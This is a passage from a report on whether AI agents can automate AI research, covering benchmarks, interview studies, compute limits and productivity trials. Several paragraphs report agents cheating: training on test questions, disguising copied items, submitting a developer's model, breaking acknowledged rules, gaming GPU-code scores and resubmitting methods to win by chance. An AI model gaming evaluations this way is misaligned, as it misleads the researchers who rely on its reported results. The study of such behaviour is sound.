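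According to a summary in Plushcap's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the organisers isolated the agents and checked the results for luck and rule-breaking, and the leading models mostly found techniques that were already known. Prime Intellect had seen the same in its May experiment. In posts collected by Trendshift, the company reported that the agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but that neither agent improved on the baseline in a phase where every idea had to pass a novelty check.

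Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote *autoresearch*, a program that reduces this kind of search to its simplest form. *AI Agents Auto-Optimize Nanochat LLM Training on One GPU* describes how an agent edits the training code, trains a small model for five minutes and measures its loss on held-out text. The agent keeps the change if the loss falls and discards it otherwise, and can run about 12 trials an hour on one GPU. In March 2026 Karpathy reported that about 700 trials over two days had produced about 20 useful changes to code he had already tuned by hand. Together they cut the time needed to train a larger model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That model had twice as many layers as the one in the trials, so the gains carried over to a modestly larger scale. However, keeping a change after a single run risks overestimating its benefit, because it may have scored well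 by chance (the winner's curse). The five-minute limit also favours changes that help a model learn quickly on one particular chip.

The most dramatic result is the 52-fold speed-up that Claude Mythos Preview achieved on Anthropic's training-code task, which Clark cites. The setting is also one of the smallest, since Prime Intellect notes that the model being optimised runs on ordinary processors, without a GPU. The size of the speed-up depends on how slow Anthropic's starting program is, just as the apparent gain from a new optimiser depends on how well its inventors tuned the old one. Frontier companies' own training code has already had years of expert attention. A person takes four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up, but a 52-fold speed-up would not necessarily take 13 times as long, because later speed-ups may be much harder to find than the first, or may follow from one good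 idea.

PostTrainBench is closer to what AI companies do. *Post-training* turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Rank and colleagues gave agents a small base model, one target test and ten hours on one H100 GPU, and let them choose the data and the method. The researchers used four base models and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, coding, calling software functions, writing and health advice. For comparison, they also scored the developers' own post-trained versions of the models. The later results come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which introduces a system of cooperating agents.

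| System | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best agent in March 2026 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer, using the model GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| Developers' own versions | 51.1% |

The best agents closed 36% of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions in March, and 72% in November. The first part of the gap was the easiest to close, because untrained models often fail by answering in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expected that correcting this would be enough to reach about 30%. The agents had far less computing power than developers, who spend thousands of GPU-hours on post-training, but they could train a model for one test even if it got worse at everything else. Developers need a model that is good at everything. On function calling,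 an agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

The agents explored little on their own. In the March experiments, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and spent its time adjusting the data and settings. TrainExplorer counters this by drawing up a list of strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers and allowing each experiment to change only one component. It switched strategy 37.5% of the time, against 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code, using the same underlying model as TrainExplorer, scored 31.7%. On one of the base models, removing the planning step cut TrainExplorer's score from 37.8% to 32.5%. Removing the one-change rule, a basic research practice that people had built into the system, cut it to 34.2%.

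Rank and colleagues also used a language model to check the agents' work for cheating, and found 23 violations by five agents in the newer runs. Some agents trained directly on the test questions. One disguised copied questions by renaming the functions in them, and another gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model. Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. The researchers gave runs with detected cheating the untrained model's score, so these runs didn't raise the averages, but the inspection may have missed some cheating. The agents had been told the rules, and at least one broke a rule it had acknowledged hours earlier.

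### Agents that rewrite research agents

An agent's results depend on its language model and on its *harness*, the surrounding code that determines which attempt the agent builds on, what it remembers and how it checks results. The harness is a program, so an agent can try to improve it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system that does this. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then works on a fixed set of tasks at a fixed cost. The outer agent keeps the rewrite if the inner agent's solutions score better on hidden data.

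Over eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a harness that Weco AI, the company behind the experiment, had developed by hand over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the hand-built one on four benchmarks not used for selection, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any in the original set. On another set of tasks, which involved writing fast GPU code, the share of cases in which the agent gamed the score fell from 55% to 32%, although the rewrites had not been selected for reducing this behaviour.

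For the same money, the later agents found better solutions to problems with a ready-made score, so the loop did make this kind of research more efficient. Much of the improvement seems to come from ordinary engineering. The first version sent its whole history to the language model at every step, while the last sent a short summary, which cut the typical prompt by a factor of 7 to 50 and left money for more attempts. The last version also divided its effort among several strategies instead of always refining the current best. One accepted change repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test failed, so part of the rise in the selection score may come from that repair.

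Self-sustaining acceleration also requires the improved agent to be better at making the next improvement. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and comparing it with the hand-built agent. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. They call the test inconclusive because the runs varied widely and more runs would have cost too much. In the original run, five of the seven improvements came in the first 50 steps and two in the last 50. This looks more like diminishing returns than acceleration, though seven improvements are too few to establish a trend. The language models themselves stayed the same throughout.

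Training the model is another way to improve an agent. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model trained on thousands of machine learning tasks to draft, debug, improve and combine programs. It was tested on a set of past Kaggle contests, with 12 hours per task on one consumer GPU. Training raised the share of medal-winning results from 39% to 61% with the harness unchanged, and a stronger search raised it to 71%. This was a single round of improvement, and the trained model did not then produce a better successor.

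### Automated alignment researchers

The clearest success on a scored task came from safety research. An *alignment failure* is behaviour that an AI system's developers don't want, such as deceiving users, flattering them or helping with harmful requests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that already had public tests. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared the score with the others.

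Chen and colleagues chose the score unusually carefully. They used three to five tests for each failure, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one further test secret, and finally had another AI system question the trained models over several turns.

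The top method beat the untrained model on the secret test for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and usually reduced the failure in the conversations. When the agents optimised a single test instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. A proxy can therefore guide an automated search well if people put enough work into building it, but one convenient benchmark may not be enough.

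Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven failures that the researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. This comparison favours the agents. They could learn from each result, while the researchers never saw how their ideas performed. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

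Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results, which suggests that the choice of direction matters little when the metric is good and trials need few resources. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, a lower rate than in PostTrainBench. In 26 of these, an agent deliberately exploited the winner's curse by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

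Another trial used a much larger model, an early version of Opus 4.8, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for it. After about 60 hours and 50 attempts, the model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had optimised for the score on this audit, so the 65% doesn't show how well the model would do on anything else.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that researchers can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why failures that researchers can't yet measure may be different. Many important alignment tasks have no clear test, and people find it hard to judge the results. Even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, automated research on these tasks could look convincing but contain serious errors. People and other agents could miss these errors, and more attempts would not reveal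 them.

### Two open questions

Kirgis and colleagues used no score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a certain kind of model for tables no longer resembles the expected data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for GPUs, and web access. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's results.

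They rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper received a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did well at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for logistics, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted the outcome had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. The agents did not invent results, and they dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them. The persona agent found that training a model to imitate only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely, a result that interested the reviewers.

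Both agents lacked a sense of how much evidence a conclusion requires. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small, handpicked or artificial datasets and abandoned them when the first results were poor. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the desired kind could work. The reviewer objected that failing with a few signals doesn't show that no signal exists. A weak experiment can miss a real effect, so a negative result is little reason to give up an idea if the experiment was weak.

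The agents also failed to abandon dead ends. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, and in 15 rounds the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both had time and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The reviews listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about these two papers.

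To check whether the software was at fault, they repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent found a realistic dataset, which the first had mostly lacked, but it used up its budget in just over two days and ran its main experiments too late. It also ended with a negative result and no new contribution.

Two failed attempts rule out very little. Agents that write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both attempts a quarter of the time, and two failures are compatible at the 95% confidence level with any success rate up to 78%. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, so two typical human papers would both be rejected more than half the time. The low scores and the similar mistakes in each run are better evidence than the number of rejections.

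The design may also have put the agents at a disadvantage. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leading members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews and most of the records so that others can check their interpretation. They could not test Fable 5, the strongest model in the speedrun comparison, because Anthropic had restricted its use for frontier AI research. They also don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open questions like these.

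### Predicting which experiment will work

A more direct test of research judgement is to ask for an experiment's result before anyone runs it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models pairs of competing ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, such as o3, did no better than chance, even when they could search for related papers. A model trained on past results did much better, picking the winner 64.4% of the time on language-processing ideas, compared with 48.9% for human experts.

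Even a modestly accurate predictor would save a lot of compute. In the earlier example with 100 candidate changes, ranking any two correctly 64.4% of the time corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between predicted and true effects, if both follow normal distributions. A researcher who ran only the top-ranked change would gain 0.44 × 2.51 ≈ 1.1 units on average, compared with 1.77 from running all 100 changes once and keeping the winner. The predictor would achieve about 60% of the gain with 1% of the experiments. It would probably do worse in practice, because small changes to one recipe are harder to tell apart than published ideas.

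*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) confirms that training helps models predict which research ideas will succeed. Small models trained on past leaderboard results did this at least as well as frontier models. But leaderboards mostly record ideas that somebody thought worth publishing, and the study did not test whether the predictions improve an actual search for ideas.

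*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested whether lessons from earlier experiments help a model predict the results of new ones, using more than 2,600 records from experiments that had taken over 171,000 GPU-hours. Giving a model lessons from the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the real results by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. In an automated search limited to a fixed number of experiments, these lessons increased the best improvement found by 15.8%, and lessons from other settings increased it by 11.6%. Across 13 models, adding lessons could help more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer.

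This kind of judgement therefore looks learnable, and AI companies have far more experimental records than they publish, including records of failures. But this judgement covers only some of the mistakes Kirgis's agents made. In all three studies, people had already chosen the benchmark and listed the options, so the models never had to decide whether a benchmark was a fair test or what to do after a surprising result.

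### Fixed scores and open questions compared

The experiments differ in how many decisions people made beforehand, and also in how much feedback the agents got.

| Experiment | Fixed by people | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | Score, training method, list of designs | Accuracy of 12,800 designs |
| Autoresearch | Score, data, length of each run | Loss after about 700 runs |
| Automated alignment researchers | Several scores, target model, training budget | Scores of about 150 methods per failure |
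| Kirgis and colleagues | Question, overall budget | About 15 rounds of review |

Results were worst where people had specified the least in advance, but the agents there also had the fewest chances to learn from their mistakes. Lack of feedback can't fully explain the poor results, because the agents left money and time unused that they could have spent on larger experiments and new attempts. Deciding that the evidence is too weak and that another experiment is worth the money and time is a research skill, and it is largely unnecessary when the score and budget are fixed.

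Novelty is not always the obstacle, either. Prime Intellect's agents failed when every idea had to be new. Chen and colleagues imposed a similar requirement in two runs, and the agents matched or beat their usual scores, although one of the two methods did worse in the follow-up conversations. The results may differ because of how much work people had already done on each problem. Speedrunners had spent two years removing the easy gains, while few people had tried, for example, to fix power-seeking in one small model with half an hour of training. Agents that are good at combining known techniques will find the most improvements where nobody has yet tried the combinations. A frontier company's training recipe is probably more like the speedrun, with many more parts to tune.

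A cleaner comparison would give agents the same question several times and specify more of the task each time, first the datasets, then the standard of evidence, then the score. If Kirgis's agents had succeeded when given the datasets, people could choose the data and leave the rest of the project to agents. If they had still given up after 14 hours, researchers would have to supervise them throughout.

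## Researchers' accounts of waiting and interpretation

Kirgis's two Claude agents failed with money left over, but researchers at AI companies often say a shortage of compute limits their work. In three interview studies, researchers were asked what their work consists of and how much AI could speed it up.

### Three interview studies

Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each, asked which parts of their work AI might take over within five years, and sorted the answers into recurring themes. Four of the eight had worked on frontier or leading open-source language models. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who imagined that AI had already automated all their research. In the largest study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating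 AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics.

All eight of Owen's participants said engineering and debugging were time-consuming. One estimated that debugging took 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Five thought an agent that could carry out well-defined experiments would greatly speed up AI research, and one of them said it would automate 60% of their own work. Another participant thought it would save only hours or days in a project of several months. Only two of the eight expected agents to write code and run experiments from a plain description within five years. AISI described agents doing so in November 2026, little more than two years after those predictions. Most of the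 group therefore underestimated how quickly AI would take over the coding.

Owen's participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned waiting, but one who used a large cluster kept a spreadsheet of planned training jobs, and another had to make sure that jobs didn't fail midway through. Most of Forethought's interviewees named the running time of experiments as the main limit on faster progress, except for small experiments, which usually take longer to code than to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, and data in five.

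Choosing a research direction takes little time, but six of Owen's participants considered it extremely important. In 15 of Field's interviews, researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many of both. A professor in the same study, however, saw no obstacle and expected AI to automate research through a "humongous search" over the choices that go into training a model. This view is close to modelling research as optimisation.

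These samples can't show how common each view is. Forethought recruited through its own contacts, and only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have seen the newest systems at work, but some participants pointed out that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also have a financial incentive to exaggerate.

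Forethought also asked for numerical estimates. In its scenario, 30 digital copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast, which multiplies cognitive labour by 900. Compute for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate. The table converts these estimates into speed-ups. The last three columns apply only to the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall AI progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
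|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 1.05 | 1.10 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.20 |

Even the highest estimate is far below 900. With equal weights, the production function discussed earlier gives speed-ups of about 10 and 5 for this much labour at ρ = −0.2 and −0.4, so the guesses are compatible with a substantial compute bottleneck. The researchers disagree about bugs partly because they use the word to cover different things. One suggested including experiments that answer a misguided question, which take better judgement as well as better code to avoid, and thought that avoiding them would save a great deal.

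### How OpenAI divided its compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work, including the "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run.

The total comes from press reports of OpenAI's projected spending, and Epoch AI calls it quite uncertain. The reports gave $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research compute, but did not clearly explain the difference between the two. If the true total was $4 billion, final runs made up 12.5% of it, which is still a small share. Epoch AI says other AI companies show the same pattern.

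This spending shows how much a company could gain from wasting fewer experiments, though not how long researchers wait for chips. If better planning saved half of the 90% that OpenAI didn't spend on final runs, it would free 4.5 times as much compute as those runs used. AI systems that choose experiments well could therefore ease a compute shortage, while systems that only write code faster would increase demand for compute.

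### A cycle of 100 hours

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours, with 40 for coding, 35 for waiting and running the experiment, and 25 for interpreting the result. These numbers are invented, because none of the three studies measured researchers' hours. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the cycle takes 4 + 35 + 25 = 64 hours, a speed-up of 1.56 times. Instant coding would cut it to 60 hours, so the speed-up from faster coding alone can't exceed 1.67 times.

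A researcher can get around part of this limit by preparing one experiment while another runs. Her output is then limited only by her own working time, which is 65 hours per result before automation and 29 hours afterwards. She gets 2.2 times as many results but needs 2.2 times as much compute. If the company's chips are already in constant use, faster coding makes the queue longer without increasing the number of finished experiments.

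The alternative is to use less compute per experiment. An agent could watch every run and stop the hopeless ones early, and researchers could use smaller models. The table adds these changes one after another, assuming waiting time falls in proportion to compute.

| Change | Coding | Waiting and running | Interpreting | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 | 1.0 |
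| Coding ten times faster | 4 | 35 | 25 | 64 | 1.56 |
| Half the runs stopped a fifth of the way through | 4 | 21 | 25 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Models that need a fifth of the compute | 4 | 4.2 | 25 | 33.2 | 3.0 |

In the last row, interpretation takes three quarters of the cycle. Even with instant coding and unlimited compute, the speed-up could not exceed a factor of 4 unless interpretation also became faster. Smaller models and shorter runs make interpretation harder, because the ranking of methods can change at full scale.

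Bugs and badly chosen experiments waste whole cycles. If a third of experiments are useless because of a bug that nobody notices until the end, each usable result takes 1.5 cycles on average, and preventing the bugs would make research 1.5 times as fast. If better choices also doubled the share of experiments that lead to an improvement, the speed of research would double. Combined with the changes in the table, these two would make research about nine times as fast. The true figure would probably be lower because the gains overlap. For example, an agent that stops faulty runs early already saves some of the time that better code would save.

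The potential gain from choosing better experiments is especially uncertain. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that many people are already very good at this, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another expected a few experiments to be worth far more than the rest. If so, AI systems that found more of these valuable experiments could speed up progress enormously.

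### Why results are hard to interpret

Interpretation often leads to more research. Owen describes how researchers who get an unexpected result go back to form hypotheses about its cause and run new experiments to test them. The 25 hours in the example could therefore contain several smaller cycles, each with its own coding and waiting.

A failed experiment may mean that the idea is bad or that the code is wrong. One of Owen's participants asked what to conclude when an agent tries a method from a paper and reports that it failed. Suppose 30 of 100 ideas are good and the agent implements 70% of ideas correctly. It would confirm 21 good ideas and report 79 failures, including the other nine good ones. Repeating all 79 experiments with the same agent would recover only about six of the nine, even if its mistakes were independent. Error messages help with some bugs, but another participant said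 the hardest bugs produce no error messages, only mathematically wrong results.

A successful experiment can be just as ambiguous if it changed two things at once. Suppose a researcher changes the training data and the learning-rate schedule together, and the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.97. To find out why, she has to test each change separately. If the new data alone gives 2.98 and the new schedule alone gives 3.01, the schedule helps only in combination with the new data. Testing every combination of two changes takes four runs, but testing every combination of ten takes 1,024. Frontier training recipes contain many more than ten choices, so researchers have to guess which combinations matter.

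When a method fails, another possible explanation is that the model was too small. Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

Metrics can also conflict. If a change raises a model's mathematics score by two points and lowers its writing score by one, whether to keep it depends on how much the company values each skill, which the experiment can't measure. Random variation makes such conflicts more common. If a laboratory checks 20 independent benchmarks and each has a 5% chance of showing a false decline, a harmless change will show a false decline on at least one of them 64% of the time. But ignoring small declines is also risky. Interconnects cites an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering as an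 example of how easily a company can spoil a model while adding abilities.

Handing the coding to an agent may lengthen interpretation. One of Owen's participants argued that writing new code yourself, and keeping track of the decisions it involves, is part of understanding the experiment. If a researcher needs ten extra hours to study the agent's code, the 64-hour cycle becomes 74 hours, and the speed-up falls from 1.56 to 1.35. Agents could reduce these extra hours by keeping good records. A Forethought interviewee expected AI researchers to document their code well and perhaps log why they ran each experiment and what they learned from it.

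### Lambert's argument and Greenblatt's reply

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Tülu 3 model, thinks such difficulties will prevent runaway progress. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) says recursive self-improvement requires AI models to produce better ones, each generation to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process to continue without losing efficiency. Lambert expects AI to become central to research, but with more waste and repetition as companies add compute and agents, so that progress would look closer to linear than exponential.

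He thinks one source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single loss, but the best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many metrics. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He also doubts that progress on some tasks will necessarily make a model better at designing experiments.

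Friction does not always stop a feedback loop from accelerating. If each improvement would make the next one 1.3 times as large without friction, losing about 23% of each gain would end the acceleration. If each improvement would make the next one three times as large, the losses would have to reach two thirds. Examples of friction alone can't show which case is closer to reality.

In an earlier version of the argument, published in Interconnects in 2025, Lambert wrote that research depends on looking through data, building intuitions and starting large runs on a hunch. In his reply, Greenblatt accepts that automating engineering alone would bring a limited speed-up, perhaps about threefold. He expects much larger gains from AI systems that are better than people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data. He thinks people would need roughly 3 to 10 years to get from automated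 engineering to such systems if they had a fixed stock of chips and no help from AI. They might do it by rewarding models for ideas that improve small models, or for correctly predicting the results of training runs.

The disagreement is largely about whether a model can learn research judgement from results that a computer can check. Models learned to predict which published ideas would work, which supports Greenblatt's view, but agents made errors of judgement on open questions, which supports Lambert's. Both findings come from small studies, and neither shows what a company could achieve by training on its own experimental records.

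Lambert's 2025 article suggests another test of the claim. If extra research compute led to very rapid progress, companies would give research priority over serving customers, so a falling share of compute for research would count against a feedback loop. Greenblatt sees this as some evidence about the returns to research today, but points out that they could be very different once AI systems do the research.

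### Data and feedback from the real world

A company may also have to wait for data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents both sides of the dispute over this. Forethought's Tom Davidson is optimistic, partly because AI can write mathematics and coding problems, check the answers and train on those that are correct. He also expects AI to need less data in future. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so learning can clearly be much more efficient. He thinks an AI system that could quickly learn many kinds of digital work might need only a little data from the physical world.

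Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the data needed to automate AI research doesn't exist. People have never written down most of what they know about coordinating dozens of projects or running huge computing clusters. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for several frontier developers, reports a shortage of the experts needed to design them.

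Money may solve some of these problems. According to Transformer, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on compute, and some people guess that generating data takes up about 20% of compute. If that share applied to OpenAI's 2024 research budget, about 70% would remain for experiments and other research.

Data on how the physical world behaves is harder to get. One of Forethought's interviewees said that work on robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors has to wait for real measurements, however much AI labour is available. The researcher suggested using that labour to build laboratories that deliver results faster. These examples count more against the idea that AI would soon master every field than against a speed-up in AI research, because most AI experiments run on chips.

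Even in AI research, companies sometimes need to see how people use a model. Suppose one experiment in ten requires a two-week trial with users. The average cycle rises from 100 hours to about 134, and coding ten times faster then makes the whole cycle 1.37 times as fast instead of 1.56. The delay would shrink if AI systems could imitate users well enough to replace most of the trials, but the company would still need some real trials to check the imitation.

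### How far self-reports can be trusted

Five of Owen's participants said the best way to track automation would be to measure how much more productive researchers become with AI. People's own estimates may not be good enough for this, judging by a randomised trial that METR ran with software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers described each task and predicted how long it would take before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use.

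The developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Among outside experts, economists had forecast a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

The trial still relied on self-reports, but the developers only had to report how long each task had taken, and random assignment supplied the comparison. Someone who says that AI has doubled their speed must also estimate how long the same work would have taken without it, and the developers were bad at this.

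The measured slowdown is now out of date. Developers in the first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they worked on large, familiar projects with strict standards. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

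METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and lower pay may have deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

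Holding back even a few such tasks could hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9.5 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total by a third, from 120 hours to 80. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will measure a reduction of 5%. Even the one-third reduction might overstate the benefit, because without AI the developer might never have thought the two long tasks worth doing.

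An outside reanalysis suggests that this kind of selection mattered. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much, and the tasks they held back were probably among those where it would have helped most. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%, but this was the highest of 57 estimates and may be partly due to luck.

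With newer tools, some developers also found it difficult to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was busy. Researchers who prepare one experiment while another runs would have the same difficulty.

Both trials measured software development, which is closest to the coding step of the research cycle. In the 100-hour example, an 18% cut in coding time would save 7.2 hours and speed up the whole cycle by only 8%. Agents have improved greatly since the trials, but someone who notices only the faster coding could still overestimate the effect on research as a whole. Anthropic's polls of its own staff have the same problem, because respondents also have to compare their work with what they would have done without AI.

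## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

A poll of researchers measures how fast people think they work, but a forecaster needs to know how fast a company's models improve. Several steps separate the two. AI agents write more code, so researchers can run more experiments. Some experiments lead to better training methods, so the company's scores on a capability index rise faster, and models with higher scores should be more useful. A gain can shrink at every step, because extra code may be padding, experiments may wait for chips, most ideas fail, and models may improve mainly at tasks that resemble benchmarks.

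Anthropic's figures for code and staff productivity are much larger than the change in its capability index:

| Step | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level |
| Code | Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Research work | Share of AI research that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% |
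| Research work | Staff estimates of their own speed-up, October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Capability index | Rate of increase since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9 times |

The evidence on the number of experiments is anecdotal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) relays an Anthropic researcher's remark that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI assistance.

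### Code and research tasks

Merging code means adding it to a company's shared codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) calls the eightfold rise in merged lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the measure counts lines regardless of quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the rise still implies a large gain. He calculates that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents alone have more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's output under every economic model he considers. Others at METR disagree.

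The effect of extra code on research output depends on how much code matters to research. In a simple model, output is proportional to C^s · W^(1−s), where C is the amount of code, W is all other work and s is the weight of code. Eight times the code doubles output if s is one third, since 8^(1/3) = 2, but multiplies it by only 1.7 if s is a quarter. If half the new lines are padding, useful code has grown fourfold, and output grows by a factor of 1.6 when s is one third.

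Claude's share of the code is even harder to interpret. If an engineer merges eight times as much code and Claude writes 80% of it, the engineer still writes 1.6 times as much as before they had agents. Engineers who mostly direct and review are unlikely to type more than they used to. Claude's true share may therefore be well above 80%, or some of its code may be counted as written by people. The share also can't rise above 100%, so it will soon stop reflecting improvements.

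Success on loosely specified tasks is more informative. Anthropic reported that in May 2026 Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Tom's Hardware points out that all these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after it filed to go public.

Anthropic also measures the automation of its research as a whole, using its R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the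 remaining work is no harder to delegate than the first quarter, which Anthropic probably chose because it was easy.

The index also can't be converted directly into speed. If 26% of the work took no human time and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. If AI assistance also halved the time for the rest, research would be 2.7 times as fast. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much Claude helps with the work it doesn't lead.

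### Staff polls

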